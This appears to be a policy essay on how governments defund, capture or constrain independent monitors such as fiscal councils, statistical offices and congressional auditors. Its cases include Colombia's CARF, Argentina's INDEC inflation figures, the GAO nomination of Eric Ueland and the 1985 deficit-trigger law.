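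Rules on how an agency publishes its numbers may be a more reliable safeguard than limits on dismissing its head. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must do their work. A law that fixed publication dates and required advance notice of new methods would probably still bind an agency head whom the president could dismiss. The Census Bureau's 60-day rule is less secure because it limits the president's power to remove the director.

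Congress could also put a board in charge and require a quorum for any decision. A quorum can prevent a president from acting through a few loyal members of a regulator, but it could also let a president stop a monitor from publishing by dismissing enough of its board. A safer rule would let career staff publish on schedule even if every board seat were empty.

Those staff may also lose protection. Slaughter's case left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officials, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling's reasoning could extend to civil service protections. Groshen fears that the administration's separate plan to reclassify policy staff, which covers an estimated 50,000 federal employees, will include statisticians, even though they don't make policy. That would threaten the figures more than losing a commissioner, who sees them only once they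 are finished.

### Monitors that belong to Congress

Congress has more freedom to protect bodies that work for it, such as the CBO. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions, but may not impose them on the president.

Who appoints the head of a body can matter as much as which branch of government it belongs to. Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The president appoints the Librarian of Congress, and the Copyright Office also administers a law that applies to private parties. The Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay while she challenged the dismissal, but did not rule on whether it was lawful. The president also nominates the comptroller general,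 who heads Congress's audit office, the GAO, but the president has no role in appointing the CBO's director.

Because the CBO belongs to Congress, either chamber can dismiss its director by a simple majority, as the failed resolution against Swagel proposed. Congress could pass a law requiring the agreement of both chambers or a two-thirds vote, but a later Congress could repeal it.

A congressional monitor also cannot enforce its own findings. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts when the deficit was too high, and the president had to order the cuts exactly as the comptroller general calculated them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck this down, because Congress could remove the comptroller general and so could not give him a role in carrying out the law. An AI monitor inside Congress could report that the benefits agency would need 14 months to take back its work,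 but could not order the agency to start hiring. A law that made the monitor's estimate binding on the president would risk the same objection.

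## How do governments defund or abolish their monitors?

A government that cannot easily dismiss the head of a monitor can still cut the monitor's funding in an ordinary annual budget. Finance ministries often help set the budgets of fiscal councils, which spend most of their time checking those same ministries. In slides from 2020, the OECD analyst Nicol reported that fewer than half of parliamentary budget offices in OECD countries had their own line in the national budget, and even fewer had multi-year funding commitments.

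### Colombia's fiscal rule committee

Colombia's Congress created the Autonomous Fiscal Rule Committee (CARF), the country's fiscal council, in 2021 on the government's initiative. Its expert members meet once a month, and a small staff does the analysis. The committee reaches its own technical conclusions, but its money comes from the finance ministry's part of the budget. Because the staff work on service contracts, the ministry can end their work without dismissing anyone, by providing too little money for a full year of contracts.

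In June 2025 Colombia's government suspended the country's fiscal rule for three years, against the advice of its fiscal council, CARF. A month later the finance ministry raised planned spending and the planned deficit for 2026, and CARF (2025) published another unfavourable opinion, which found no valid reason for the change. Later that year the ministry decided how much funding CARF would receive.

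CARF had asked for 3,229 million pesos for 2026, enough to hire two more analysts. On 15 December the ministry told it by email that it would get 2,230 million, or about $600,000. CARF replied that it needed at least 2,945 million to operate all year. It sent the ministry five letters explaining its needs, but the final budget decree of 31 December kept the lower figure. CARF's *Informe del Comité Autónomo de la Regla Fiscal al Congreso* (2026), published in April, warned legislators that the committee's staff could work only until 31 October.

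The gap between the minimum and the allocation was about $190,000. *Colombia fiscal watchdog says it will shut down later this year* (Bocanegra, 2026) reported that CARF would first stop monitoring the public finances and eventually stop issuing the opinions the law requires. According to the same article, CARF estimated that Colombia needed to cut spending by 74.1 trillion pesos to avoid default. CARF's budget was 0.003 percent of that sum.

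The ministry did not immediately explain the cut when Reuters asked. It could have pointed out that CARF committed only 78 percent of its money in 2024, though CARF committed 95 percent, or 2,197 million pesos, in 2025. CARF's 2026 allocation was slightly more than that amount, while the minimum it asked for was 34 percent more. A budget official could reasonably have questioned an increase of that size. CARF called the 3.3 percent cut in its allocation unprecedented, but its own table shows a fall of 5.7 percent in 2024.

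General austerity is a less convincing explanation, because the ministry's own operating budget grew by 8.8 percent in 2026. After inflation, CARF's budget was 23.3 percent smaller than in 2022, its first year of work. Over the same period, its average monthly output of reports and opinions grew more than fivefold, partly because the ministry kept requesting opinions. CARF paid eight staff from its own budget, one more than the legal minimum, and had a ninth on a contract with the Inter-American Development Bank. The law allows it to commission specialist studies, but it had no money for them in 2023 or 2024.

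CARF told Congress that the allocation reflected a bias against it. Its president, Juan Carlos Ramírez, was more cautious when a radio interviewer raised possible tensions with the government, answering "we try not to take it that way", according to Blu Radio's *La economía podría enfrentar una crisis en 1, 2 o 3 años*. The circumstances give grounds for suspicion. President Gustavo Petro had criticised CARF's recommendations, and his finance minister missed every committee session between October 2025 and April 2026. CARF had also correctly warned that the government was overestimating revenue and underestimating investment spending in its 2025 budget. The deficit before interest reached 3.5 percent of GDP, against a target of 2.4 percent.

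The timing fits less well with an attempt to silence CARF. Petro's term ended in August 2026, so the money would run out under his successor. CARF kept publishing during Petro's last months in office, although it had to reduce its work plan for the year.

### How CARF stayed open

CARF stayed open after 31 October. On 9 November, *Comité de Regla Fiscal asegura que la salud y subsidios de energía* (Mercado, 2026) quoted Ramírez warning that the 2027 budget did not properly fund health care, energy subsidies or reconstruction after an August earthquake. CARF also assessed the economic rescue bill that the new government sent to Congress on 29 October.

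Neither CARF nor the ministry appears to have explained publicly who paid for this work. In April CARF said it needed a transfer within the 2026 budget to keep operating until December, and the new government may have arranged one. Congress approved extra spending and transfers on 24 and 25 November, but the main uses listed in Semana's *Gobierno consigue recursos para tapar huecos presupuestales y financiar la reconstrucción* were earthquake relief, pensions for poor older people, electricity debts and the armed forces. That money would also have come more than three weeks after CARF expected to run out of money. The committee might instead have made its existing funds last longer or found outside support, as it had for its ninth staff member.

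CARF continued to contradict the government regardless of who paid for it. It forecast a total deficit of 7.8 percent of GDP for 2026, against the official 7.2 percent, according to Valora Analitik's *CARF proyectó un crecimiento económico en 2026 de 2,5 %*. The ministry expected its rescue bill to stabilise public debt at around 64 percent of GDP. Semana reported that CARF instead estimated 78.1 percent by 2030 because it left out future spending cuts that were still uncertain and did not accept the ministry's optimistic growth forecast. Ramírez did call the overall size of the government's planned adjustment "relatively reasonable" in Blu Radio's *El presupuesto de 2027 mantiene sus vacíos*.

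A change of government probably helped CARF, since the new ministers could blame their predecessors for the deficits it had criticised. They will have less reason to protect it once they are responsible for the deficits themselves. CARF has asked for 3,396 million pesos for 2027, and whether it gets the money again depends on the ministry it monitors.

### Hungary's first and second councils

Hungary's fiscal council lost its analysts and did not recover in the same form. It began work in 2009 under George Kopits, a former IMF official, with its own staff to make forecasts and estimate the cost of bills. Viktor Orbán's government took office the next year. After the council criticised the government's budget policy, parliament cut the council's mandate and resources. Nicol uses the case to argue for protecting councils' money from politicians.

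Hungary kept the name of its Fiscal Council but changed its members. Two of the three are now the heads of the central bank and the State Audit Office, and the country's president appoints the third, who chairs the council. Mihály Varga, the central bank governor in 2025, had until recently been Orbán's finance minister.

This council can still put some pressure on the government. In May 2025 it warned that the draft budget for 2026 relied on optimistic growth and held too little money in reserve. The government then raised the reserve from 50 billion to 192 billion forints and cut other spending by the same amount. It kept its growth forecast of 4.1 percent, although the IMF expected 2.6 percent.

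Under Article 44 of Hungary's constitution, which took effect in 2012, parliament needs the Fiscal Council's prior consent to adopt a budget. The council checks whether the budget complies with Article 36, which requires it to reduce public debt relative to GDP while the debt exceeds half of GDP. The council can therefore block a budget that fails this test, although D&T's *Hungary’s Fiscal Council Raises Alarm Over 2026 Budget Draft* (2025) describes it as unable to veto the budget. It has no general right to reject a budget it considers unwise.

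Even this narrow veto depends on forecasts. Suppose debt starts at 73 percent of GDP, prices rise by 3.6 percent and the deficit is 3.7 percent of GDP, as the 2026 draft assumed. With growth of 4.1 percent, debt falls to about 71.5 percent of GDP. With growth of 2.5 percent, it falls only to about 72.5 percent, and a deficit half a point larger would erase that reduction. A council with too few analysts to challenge the growth forecast may have to approve a budget it would otherwise have grounds to block.

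The new council thus has a legal power that most fiscal councils lack, but less capacity to produce its own analysis. Hungary's president may dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by 31 March, so a council loyal to one party could threaten a government formed by another by vetoing its budget.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress closed one of its own monitors, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1995. It had created the office in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch for advice about science and technology. The office studied subjects from missile defence to medical costs and set out policy options, usually without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. By the mid-1990s the office had fewer than 200 permanent staff and cost around $22 million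 a year.

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own spending. They argued that reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often came too late to influence legislation, and that Congress could get similar advice from its audit office, its research service or the National Academies. Some also considered OTA biased towards Democrats, partly because it had questioned President Reagan's missile defence plans in the 1980s.

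OTA's defenders included Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who led an effort to save it. They replied that the office cost very little compared with the programmes it examined, and that its bipartisan board gave both parties a say in its work. They also valued its ability to spend more than a year on a difficult subject, something the research service rarely had time to do. The complaint about speed was still reasonable, because even an excellent report is of little use to legislators if it arrives after they vote.

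Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) only enough money to shut down, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress did not repeal the law that created OTA, so new funding would be enough to reopen it.

Several members of Congress tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, repeatedly sought money for it in the 2000s. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out. By then the Government Accountability Office had created a larger science and technology team. A review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies instead of reviving OTA.

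Like the benefits agency's contract, the closure was formally easy to reverse but difficult in practice. The specialists had left long ago, and other agencies had taken over some of their work. Reviving the agency became more expensive each year, and opponents could argue more convincingly that Congress could manage without it.

### Slow erosion in Ireland and the United States

A monitor can also lose its capacity without any decision to close it. The Currency reported that budget constraints had forced the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council to scale back its activities. In its August 2025 risk register, released under freedom of information law, the council gave this problem the highest possible score and called for management's "immediate attention". New EU fiscal rules were likely to add to the council's work.

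Ireland had deliberately protected its fiscal council from sudden cuts. Under the 2012 law that established the council, its money comes from a central fund, without an annual vote by parliament. The same law caps the payment at an amount that rises only with inflation. The cap makes it harder for a minister to punish the council, but also keeps its budget from growing with its duties. Nothing suggests that the government designed the cap to weaken the council.

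The BLS lost capacity partly because its budget had been nearly flat for more than a decade, as former commissioner Groshen explained in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026). If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a flat budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Congress can cause that loss without ever cutting the budget, so no single year's budget looks like an attack.

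The loss of staff was much faster. After President Trump took office in January 2025, senior officials left through early retirement and buyouts, and a federal hiring freeze stopped the bureau from filling their posts. The American Statistical Association found in December 2025 that staffing had fallen by 20 percent since fiscal year 2024, and Bloomberg Tax later put the loss at nearly a quarter. In February 2026, the bureau's website listed 13 of its 35 leadership posts as vacant. Groshen said that economists with doctorates were collecting data, which field staff normally do.

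The administration applied the buyouts and the freeze across much of the government to shrink the federal workforce. Both began months before Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, so they cannot have been a response to the jobs report of August 2025. Users of the figures lose information whatever the motive. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, thought that withholding resources and attacking public trust might do more lasting damage than direct interference, which whistleblowers would expose.

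Slow erosion would be especially hard to detect in an AI monitor. Its most useful work might be an annual exercise in which caseworkers at a benefits agency decide a sample of claims without the AI system. This would cost far more than a questionnaire asking managers how quickly they could switch back. A monitor with a flat budget would be tempted to drop the exercise and keep the questionnaire. It could still publish a figure every year, but the figure would depend on what managers chose to report.

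### Who controlled the money and what reversed the cuts

| Monitor | Who controlled the money | Speed of the loss | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARF, Colombia | Finance ministry | Ten months from the budget decree to the expected closure | Still working in November 2026, with the source of its money unclear |
| First fiscal council, Hungary | Parliament, under the governing majority | Within about two years of its creation | A council with different members and fewer resources replaced it |
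| OTA, United States | Congress | Less than a year after an election | Other agencies took over some of its work, and attempts to revive it failed |
| Fiscal Advisory Council, Ireland | A legal cap linked to inflation | Gradual | The council scaled back its activities |
| BLS, United States | Congress set the budget, while the administration controlled hiring | A decade of flat budgets, then about a fifth of staff in little more than a year | More than a third of leadership posts were still vacant in February 2026 |

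Taking control of its funding away from the finance ministry would have helped CARF, but a similar change would not have saved OTA. Congress already funded OTA and used its reports, but closed it when a new majority had other priorities. Hungary's parliament did not protect its council either, because the government the council had criticised controlled the majority.

A slow cut gives a monitor time to find help. CARF could warn Congress six months before its money would run out, and voters replaced the government in the meantime. Hungary's council had no comparable chance. But a warning helps only if someone else can provide the money, and CARF's most likely source was still the finance ministry. CARF's small size probably made a rescue easier, since a ministry can find $190,000 without cutting much elsewhere. The BLS would need years to replace hundreds of experienced statisticians, even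 if Congress funded the positions immediately.

Governments sometimes have good reasons to cut a monitor. Its reports may come too late, as critics said of OTA, or another body may do the same work more cheaply. Outsiders can judge these reasons better if the government gives them before the cut and names the tasks it wants to end. OTA's opponents made their case openly and Congress voted on it. Colombia's ministry left all of CARF's legal duties in place, asked it for more opinions and gave it less money than the year before.

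## How are monitors captured, and how do outsiders find out?

A government that can choose who runs its monitor may not need to cut the monitor's budget, because a loyal head can leave awkward work undone. The risk is greatest where the head serves a long term, as at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Argentina's government instead captured its statistical office by replacing the specialists who calculated inflation.

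### The nomination of Eric Ueland

GAO has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Among other things, it checks whether the president spends money as Congress directed. If GAO finds that the White House is unlawfully withholding funds, its head, the comptroller general, can sue for their release. The Supreme Court indicated in autumn 2025 that nobody else can bring such a case, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*, which summarises reporting by Politico.

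Most of these disputes involve the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). GAO has found that OMB broke the impoundment law 12 times under President Trump, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). In September 2026, GAO also concluded that Trump's cancellation of $810 million in spending was illegal. OMB's director, Russell Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" (Krawzak, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, 2026). Vought has also said that GAO shouldn't exist.

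Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and a senior colleague, Orice Williams Brown, took over as acting head. On 16 November 2026, about two weeks after elections in which Republicans lost control of the next Congress, Trump nominated Eric Ueland to the post. Ueland was one of Vought's deputies at OMB and had spent much of his career as a Republican Senate aide.

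At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland told senators, "I'm not here as a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody." He promised to resist interference and to ask GAO's lawyers when he should stay out of a case. Unlike Vought, he said GAO should exist. He also argued that his experience at OMB would help GAO get results, since 30 items remained open on its list of high-risk government programmes. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that he told Senator Maggie Hassan he had spoken to Vought about the job only once, to say he wanted it.

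Ueland was less reassuring about the impoundment cases. He said he had chosen not to read GAO's findings that OMB had broken the law, because he did not want to prejudge them. Since he was helping to run OMB, this was not the reasonable precaution it would have been for an outsider. In written answers, he called himself "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts clarify the president's powers.

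Ueland's critics included more than 20 former inspectors general and 540 former GAO employees. The former employees warned that if one party saw GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. They did not claim that he would falsify audits. If they are right, the appointment could damage GAO even if he kept all his promises.

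The committee advanced Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Republican leaders hoped to confirm more than 100 nominees in a single vote before the session ended. But any senator can keep a name out of such a package, as Jewish Insider's *Sen. Thom Tillis blocks advancement of Sarah Rogers to lead USAGM* (2026) explains in the case of another nominee. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept Ueland out. Tillis called him a "wonderful human being" but objected that nobody had consulted the Democrats, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). John Curtis, another Republican with doubts, decided to support Ueland after receiving assurances about GAO's independence.

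As of 4 December 2026, the Senate had not voted on the nomination. Republican leaders could still give Ueland a separate vote, but that would take up scarce floor time. Hassan, who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support. Trump would have to nominate that person, so the post could stay vacant for much longer.

### Two accounts of the selection process

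Congress tried to prevent a partisan choice of comptroller general when it wrote the appointment law in 1980. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee heads must recommend at least three people to the president. National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General* describes the purpose as protecting GAO's independence through cooperation between the parties, the two chambers and the president. But the majority party holds more seats, and in 2026 the commission had six Republicans and four Democrats.

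Democrats say Republican leaders bypassed the commission. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that on the afternoon of 11 November, Republican committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names by 8 a.m. the next day. Senator Gary Peters, a member of the commission, said it never met to discuss candidates. Republican Senator Lisa Murkowski agreed and complained that Congress was ignoring its own law, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*.

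Republicans say the White House did receive recommendations. *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that cites Roll Call, reports that the six Republican members recommended Ueland and two others, a medical equipment executive and a longtime congressional aide. It adds that the law does not explicitly require both parties to agree on the candidates. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that each party had submitted its own list when Barack Obama was president.

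Six members can send a list without the commission meeting, so both accounts could be true on that point. They conflict over whether the White House had the list before it made its choice. Raw Story, which is hostile to Trump, says it did not. The White House was at least considering Ueland before anyone asked the Democrats for names. The Washington Sun had reported in October that the administration was floating him for the job, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* (2026).

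Earlier appointments support Paul only in part. In 1981 the commission met and agreed on eight candidates, and Ronald Reagan chose one. In the 1990s it interviewed candidates and deliberated for months but could not agree, so each party sent its own list. Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both. The parties also sent separate lists to Barack Obama in 2010, after about two years' work, and the Senate confirmed his choice, Dodaro, without opposition. Dodaro and Walker therefore overstated the precedent when they wrote in Fortune that the commission had jointly produced a list since 1980. Separate lists were normal, but the commission had always interviewed candidates and deliberated first, and in 2026 it skipped both steps.

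James Lankford, a Republican senator who supported Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the spirit. The commission had gone more than ten months without meeting. A legal deadline for its first meeting would have made it harder to delay the choice until just before control of the Senate changed.

Paul himself had set a different standard at the start of the vacancy, when he said it would be a mistake to choose someone "real active in political processes" (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). In November 2026 he said he stood by that view and that the White House had asked him to advance Ueland's name. He declined to answer when reporters asked whether he had resisted.

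### Why a long term can make capture worse

A comptroller general confirmed in December 2026 would serve until December 2041, almost 13 years after Trump's presidency ends. The law bars a second term, so no one could influence the holder by offering reappointment, but the long single term would protect a captured auditor as much as an independent one.

Congress can remove a comptroller general by impeachment or by a joint resolution for one of several specified causes. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A president who benefits from a captured auditor can therefore make removal very difficult. Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at the Center for American Progress, noted that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held the presidency and both chambers, according to Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026).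 They would also need a permitted cause, although in 1986 the Supreme Court described those causes as very broad.

A shorter term would limit the damage from one bad appointment, but would give more presidents a chance to make one. Nearly every president could choose a comptroller general if the term were four years. Many never get the chance with a 15-year term, but one who does can influence the office for more than a decade, which makes the selection process more important.

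Outsiders might also struggle to recognise a captured auditor. Under Dodaro and Brown, GAO repeatedly found unlawful impoundments but never sued. If Ueland didn't sue either, nobody could tell from that alone whether he was protecting his former colleagues or being as cautious as his predecessors. Fewer findings would be more suspicious, but could also mean that the administration had started to obey the law. Better evidence would come from inside GAO, for example if its new head cancelled a nearly finished audit without giving a reason.

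### Argentina's inflation figures, 2007–2015

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistical office, INDEC. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had pressed for the names of the shops where INDEC collected prices. Bevacqua refused because the law kept them confidential. An official who knew the names could pressure those shops to hold down the prices INDEC recorded, while prices elsewhere kept rising.

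The government put someone more cooperative in charge of the index and pushed out other experienced staff, including Cynthia Pok, who ran the household survey behind the unemployment and poverty figures. INDEC kept its name and continued to publish monthly. Low inflation figures made the government look better and saved it money, because payments on part of its debt rose with official inflation.

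Private economists published their own, much higher estimates. In 2011 Moreno fined several of them 500,000 pesos each (about $120,000 at the time), accusing them of misleading consumers. They included Bevacqua, who had started producing her own price index. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began publishing the average of the private estimates without saying which firm had produced which number.

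| Year | Official inflation, December to December | Average of private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.5% | 22.8% |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 28.4% |
| 2014 | 23.9% | 38.5% |

The gap compounds from year to year. Over the three years from 2011 to 2013, prices rose by about 35 percent according to the official figures but almost doubled according to the private estimates. By those estimates, pay that kept up with official inflation would have lost about a third of its purchasing power.

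The IMF censured Argentina in February 2013 for failing to provide accurate inflation and growth figures, the first time it had censured a member over its data. A year later INDEC introduced a new national price index, which helps explain the jump in official inflation in 2014. The new figures were more realistic but still well below private estimates.

The repair began only after a change of government. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca, an economist whose firm Moreno had fined, to run INDEC. Todesca suspended the inflation figures while his staff rebuilt them, and referred users to the indexes of Buenos Aires city and San Luis province. Bevacqua returned to INDEC but left within weeks, after a dispute with Todesca about how long the work would take. INDEC resumed publication in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

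The poverty figures had been just as unreliable. INDEC put the poverty rate at under 5 percent for 2013, then stopped publishing it. In September 2016 it reported 32.2 percent. Most of that difference came from understating inflation, which had kept the poverty line below the cost of food and other essentials. INDEC now warns users to treat its figures for 2007–2015 with reservations. It can correct its methods, but it can't recover the prices its staff should have collected at the time.

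INDEC's independence came into question again in February 2026, when its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. The office had been about to replace its 2004–05 inflation basket with one based on household spending in 2017–18, but the government postponed the change because it wanted inflation to fall further first. The government had therefore influenced when a new method would take effect while knowing roughly what it would show, which advance notice of such changes should prevent. The postponement is not evidence that anyone altered a price.

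### Collecting the prices again

The economist Alberto Cavallo checked Argentina's official inflation figures without help from INDEC. From October 2007 he used software to record the prices on a large supermarket's website every day. The software tracked each product over time, so he could calculate how fast its price rose. By March 2011 his figures showed average inflation of more than 20 percent a year, against about 8 percent in the official index.

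Cavallo also built indexes from online supermarket prices in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and these stayed close to official inflation. Argentina was the only country where the two diverged widely, with online inflation almost three times the official rate. A fault in the method, such as supermarket prices rising faster than other prices, was therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap.

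Collecting prices online is cheap and fast, and a government can't easily stop it when it is done from abroad. But it misses rents, school fees, medical care and small shops without websites. A government can also distort the results by freezing prices at the big supermarkets, so that their websites show low prices for goods that are out of stock. Slight falsification would probably go undetected, because a gap of half a percentage point between the online and official figures, unlike one of 12 points, could arise just because the two indexes cover different goods.

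Some figures can't be checked against a public source such as a supermarket website. A monitor could check how quickly the benefits agency could take its work back from AI by timing former caseworkers on a sample of old claims, but it would need the agency's permission to use the files.

### Comparing related figures

False figures often conflict with other figures that the government has not changed. Suppose wages rise by 25 percent a year and official inflation is 10 percent. What those wages can buy would then grow by almost 14 percent a year and nearly double in five years. If shops sell little more than before and families do not feel richer, the inflation figure is probably wrong. In Argentina, several provincial offices continued to report much higher inflation than INDEC, and in surveys, households expected prices to rise far faster than the official rate.

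The comparison only works if the figures come from independent sources. An office that understates inflation will usually also overstate economic growth, because it uses price indexes to separate growth in output from rising prices. The two false figures will then be consistent with each other. The comparison can also cast suspicion on an honest office. A tax cut can make revenue grow more slowly than the economy, and an analyst who doesn't know about the cut could accuse the office of falsifying its figures.

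Some researchers check for invented figures by looking at first digits. In many sets of economic data, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Someone who invents numbers tends to spread the first digits more evenly. A study published in 2011 found that Greece's data departed from Benford's law more than those of any other euro-area country. However, the test can't catch someone who reduces all the genuine figures by the same percentage, because that preserves the pattern. A departure from the pattern can also have an innocent cause, so it justifies further investigation but doesn't prove fraud.

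A monitor could compare the benefits agency's claimed switching time with its payroll and training records. If the agency reported that it could take its work back in 11 months, but the records listed 30 experienced caseworkers and no trainees, the monitor would have good reason to question the claim.

### International review

International reviewers can get answers to questions that a government would ignore from a private economist, and lenders take their conclusions seriously. IMF members must give the Fund accurate data, and a country that keeps failing to do so can eventually lose access to IMF loans, then its vote and finally its membership.

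But the IMF did not censure Argentina until six years after the government removed Bevacqua, and almost five years after Cavallo began publishing his index. The IMF also had little leverage, because Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and then stopped allowing the regular reviews of its economy that members normally accept. Reviewers depend on governments for access and documents, and have to negotiate with the officials they suspect. They are better at establishing that a figure breaks an agreed standard than at discovering the problem first.

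### Former officials and current staff

In the United States, an informal group of experienced data users monitors the BLS. It includes Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, and John Sabelhaus, a former Federal Reserve official. Groshen told Straight Arrow News that the group was watching the data "like a hawk" and was in contact with BLS staff. She said in 2026 that they had found no evidence of tampering. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, reached the same conclusion from his own monitoring.

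Former officials know which tables should move together, which shortcuts would be tempting, and when an explanation for a change in method is odd. Kathy Utgoff, who ran the BLS under President George W. Bush, thought that the staff "would revolt" if anyone tampered with the data, and Groshen expected mass resignations. But protest and exposure may not stop the tampering. In Argentina, INDEC's staff protested and the public soon knew that something was wrong, but the false figures continued for almost nine years.

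Monitoring by former officials also gets weaker with time. They lose touch with the methods, and their contacts inside retire or stop talking if the government starts to punish leaks. They may miss a survey that the office never starts. Sabelhaus worried most that inconvenient data would disappear. Former officials' reassurance may not reach the public either. Between June and September 2025, the share of US adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57 to 52 percent, although nobody had found a false figure.

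### The US chief statistician

These methods work best on published figures and are less useful for noticing that a government has gained more influence over the rules for future ones. In the United States, many of those rules come from OMB, where the chief statistician coordinates the statistical agencies and chairs a council of their leaders.

Three people served as chief statistician in the first year of Trump's second term, according to FedScoop's *White House taps a new chief statistician*. Mark Calabria replaced Karin Orvis, who had held the job since 2022, in July 2025. Calabria left in January 2026, and Stuart Levenbach replaced him. Levenbach trained as a marine ecologist and already oversaw natural resources, energy, science and water at OMB. The law requires a trained and experienced professional statistician. Ecologists often use advanced statistics, so his defenders could argue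 that he qualifies, but he had not made his career in official statistics.

The budget director appoints the chief statistician without a Senate vote, so no committee questioned Levenbach about early access or changes in method. FedScoop learned of the change in chief statistician from an anonymous source and an updated government website, and the White House did not answer its questions. McEntarfer's dismissal from the BLS, by contrast, was front-page news.

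There is no sign that Calabria or Levenbach weakened a rule to help the president. Orvis also stayed at OMB to lead its work on statistics and science policy, which preserved some of the experience. Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, told Straight Arrow News that existing protections had kept the data sound so far but could not rule out politicisation later. If OMB shortened the notice period for new methods, for example, every figure could still be accurate on the day of the change, and Cavallo's software would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to read the new directive and ask why OMB had changed it.

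## Should a monitor's number set off a response automatically?

Automatic cuts in federal spending once depended on an estimate by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If OMB estimated that the deficit would be too high, the president had to order the cuts. Congress had originally tried to keep the White House from controlling that estimate, but the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement.

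### The deficit law of 1985

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in fiscal year 1985, or 5.1 percent of GDP. President Reagan and Congress could not agree on how to reduce it, so in December they passed a law to force themselves to agree later. The law, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If Congress and the president missed a target, the law required across-the-board spending cuts, called a sequester.

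The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) sets out the timetable. Each August, OMB and the CBO separately estimated the next year's deficit and averaged any differences. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, reviewed their joint report and sent his own figures to the president. The president then had to order exactly the cuts the comptroller general specified. Congress had until October to find the savings another way before the cuts took effect.

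Half of the cuts fell on defence and half on other spending. Within each half, every programme lost the same percentage, except for the state pension, food stamps and many others that were exempt. In most years, the deficit could exceed the target by up to $10 billion without triggering cuts. If it went over that margin, the cuts had to remove the whole excess. Congress could suspend the process in a recession. Senator Phil Gramm later said that the sponsors never wanted to use the sequester, but only wanted the threat of it to "force compromise and action".

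### Bowsher v. Synar

Congress gave the comptroller general the final decision because the House suspected OMB of favouring the president. Within hours of Reagan signing the law, Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against it, challenged it in court. A federal employees' union also sued, because the law had suspended increases in its members' benefits.

In July 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the challengers in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Congress may not carry out the laws it makes, so it may not control an official who does. The Court held that Congress's broad power to remove the comptroller general gave him a reason to please it, even if Congress never used that power.

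The Court found that the comptroller general's work was part of carrying out the law, because he had to judge uncertain facts and interpret the law, and the president could not change his figures. The law's defenders had argued that he only did arithmetic. They also asked the Court to cancel Congress's power to remove him and leave the trigger in place. The Court refused, since this might have put him under the president's control, and Congress would probably not have passed the law on those terms.

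Justice Blackmun dissented in *Bowsher v. Synar*, calling it unrealistic to claim that the comptroller general was subservient to Congress. He also thought Congress could give powers like the comptroller general's to an official the president could not dismiss at will. But he relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court overruled in June 2026. An American monitor whose figure binds the president would therefore either break the rule in *Bowsher* or have a head the president can probably dismiss.

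Congress had expected a legal challenge, and the law included a fallback that took effect after the ruling. A joint committee would turn the two budget offices' estimates into a resolution within five days, and both chambers then had to vote on it without amendments. The cuts were no longer automatic and would take effect only if the resolution passed and the president signed it.

### The White House takes over the trigger

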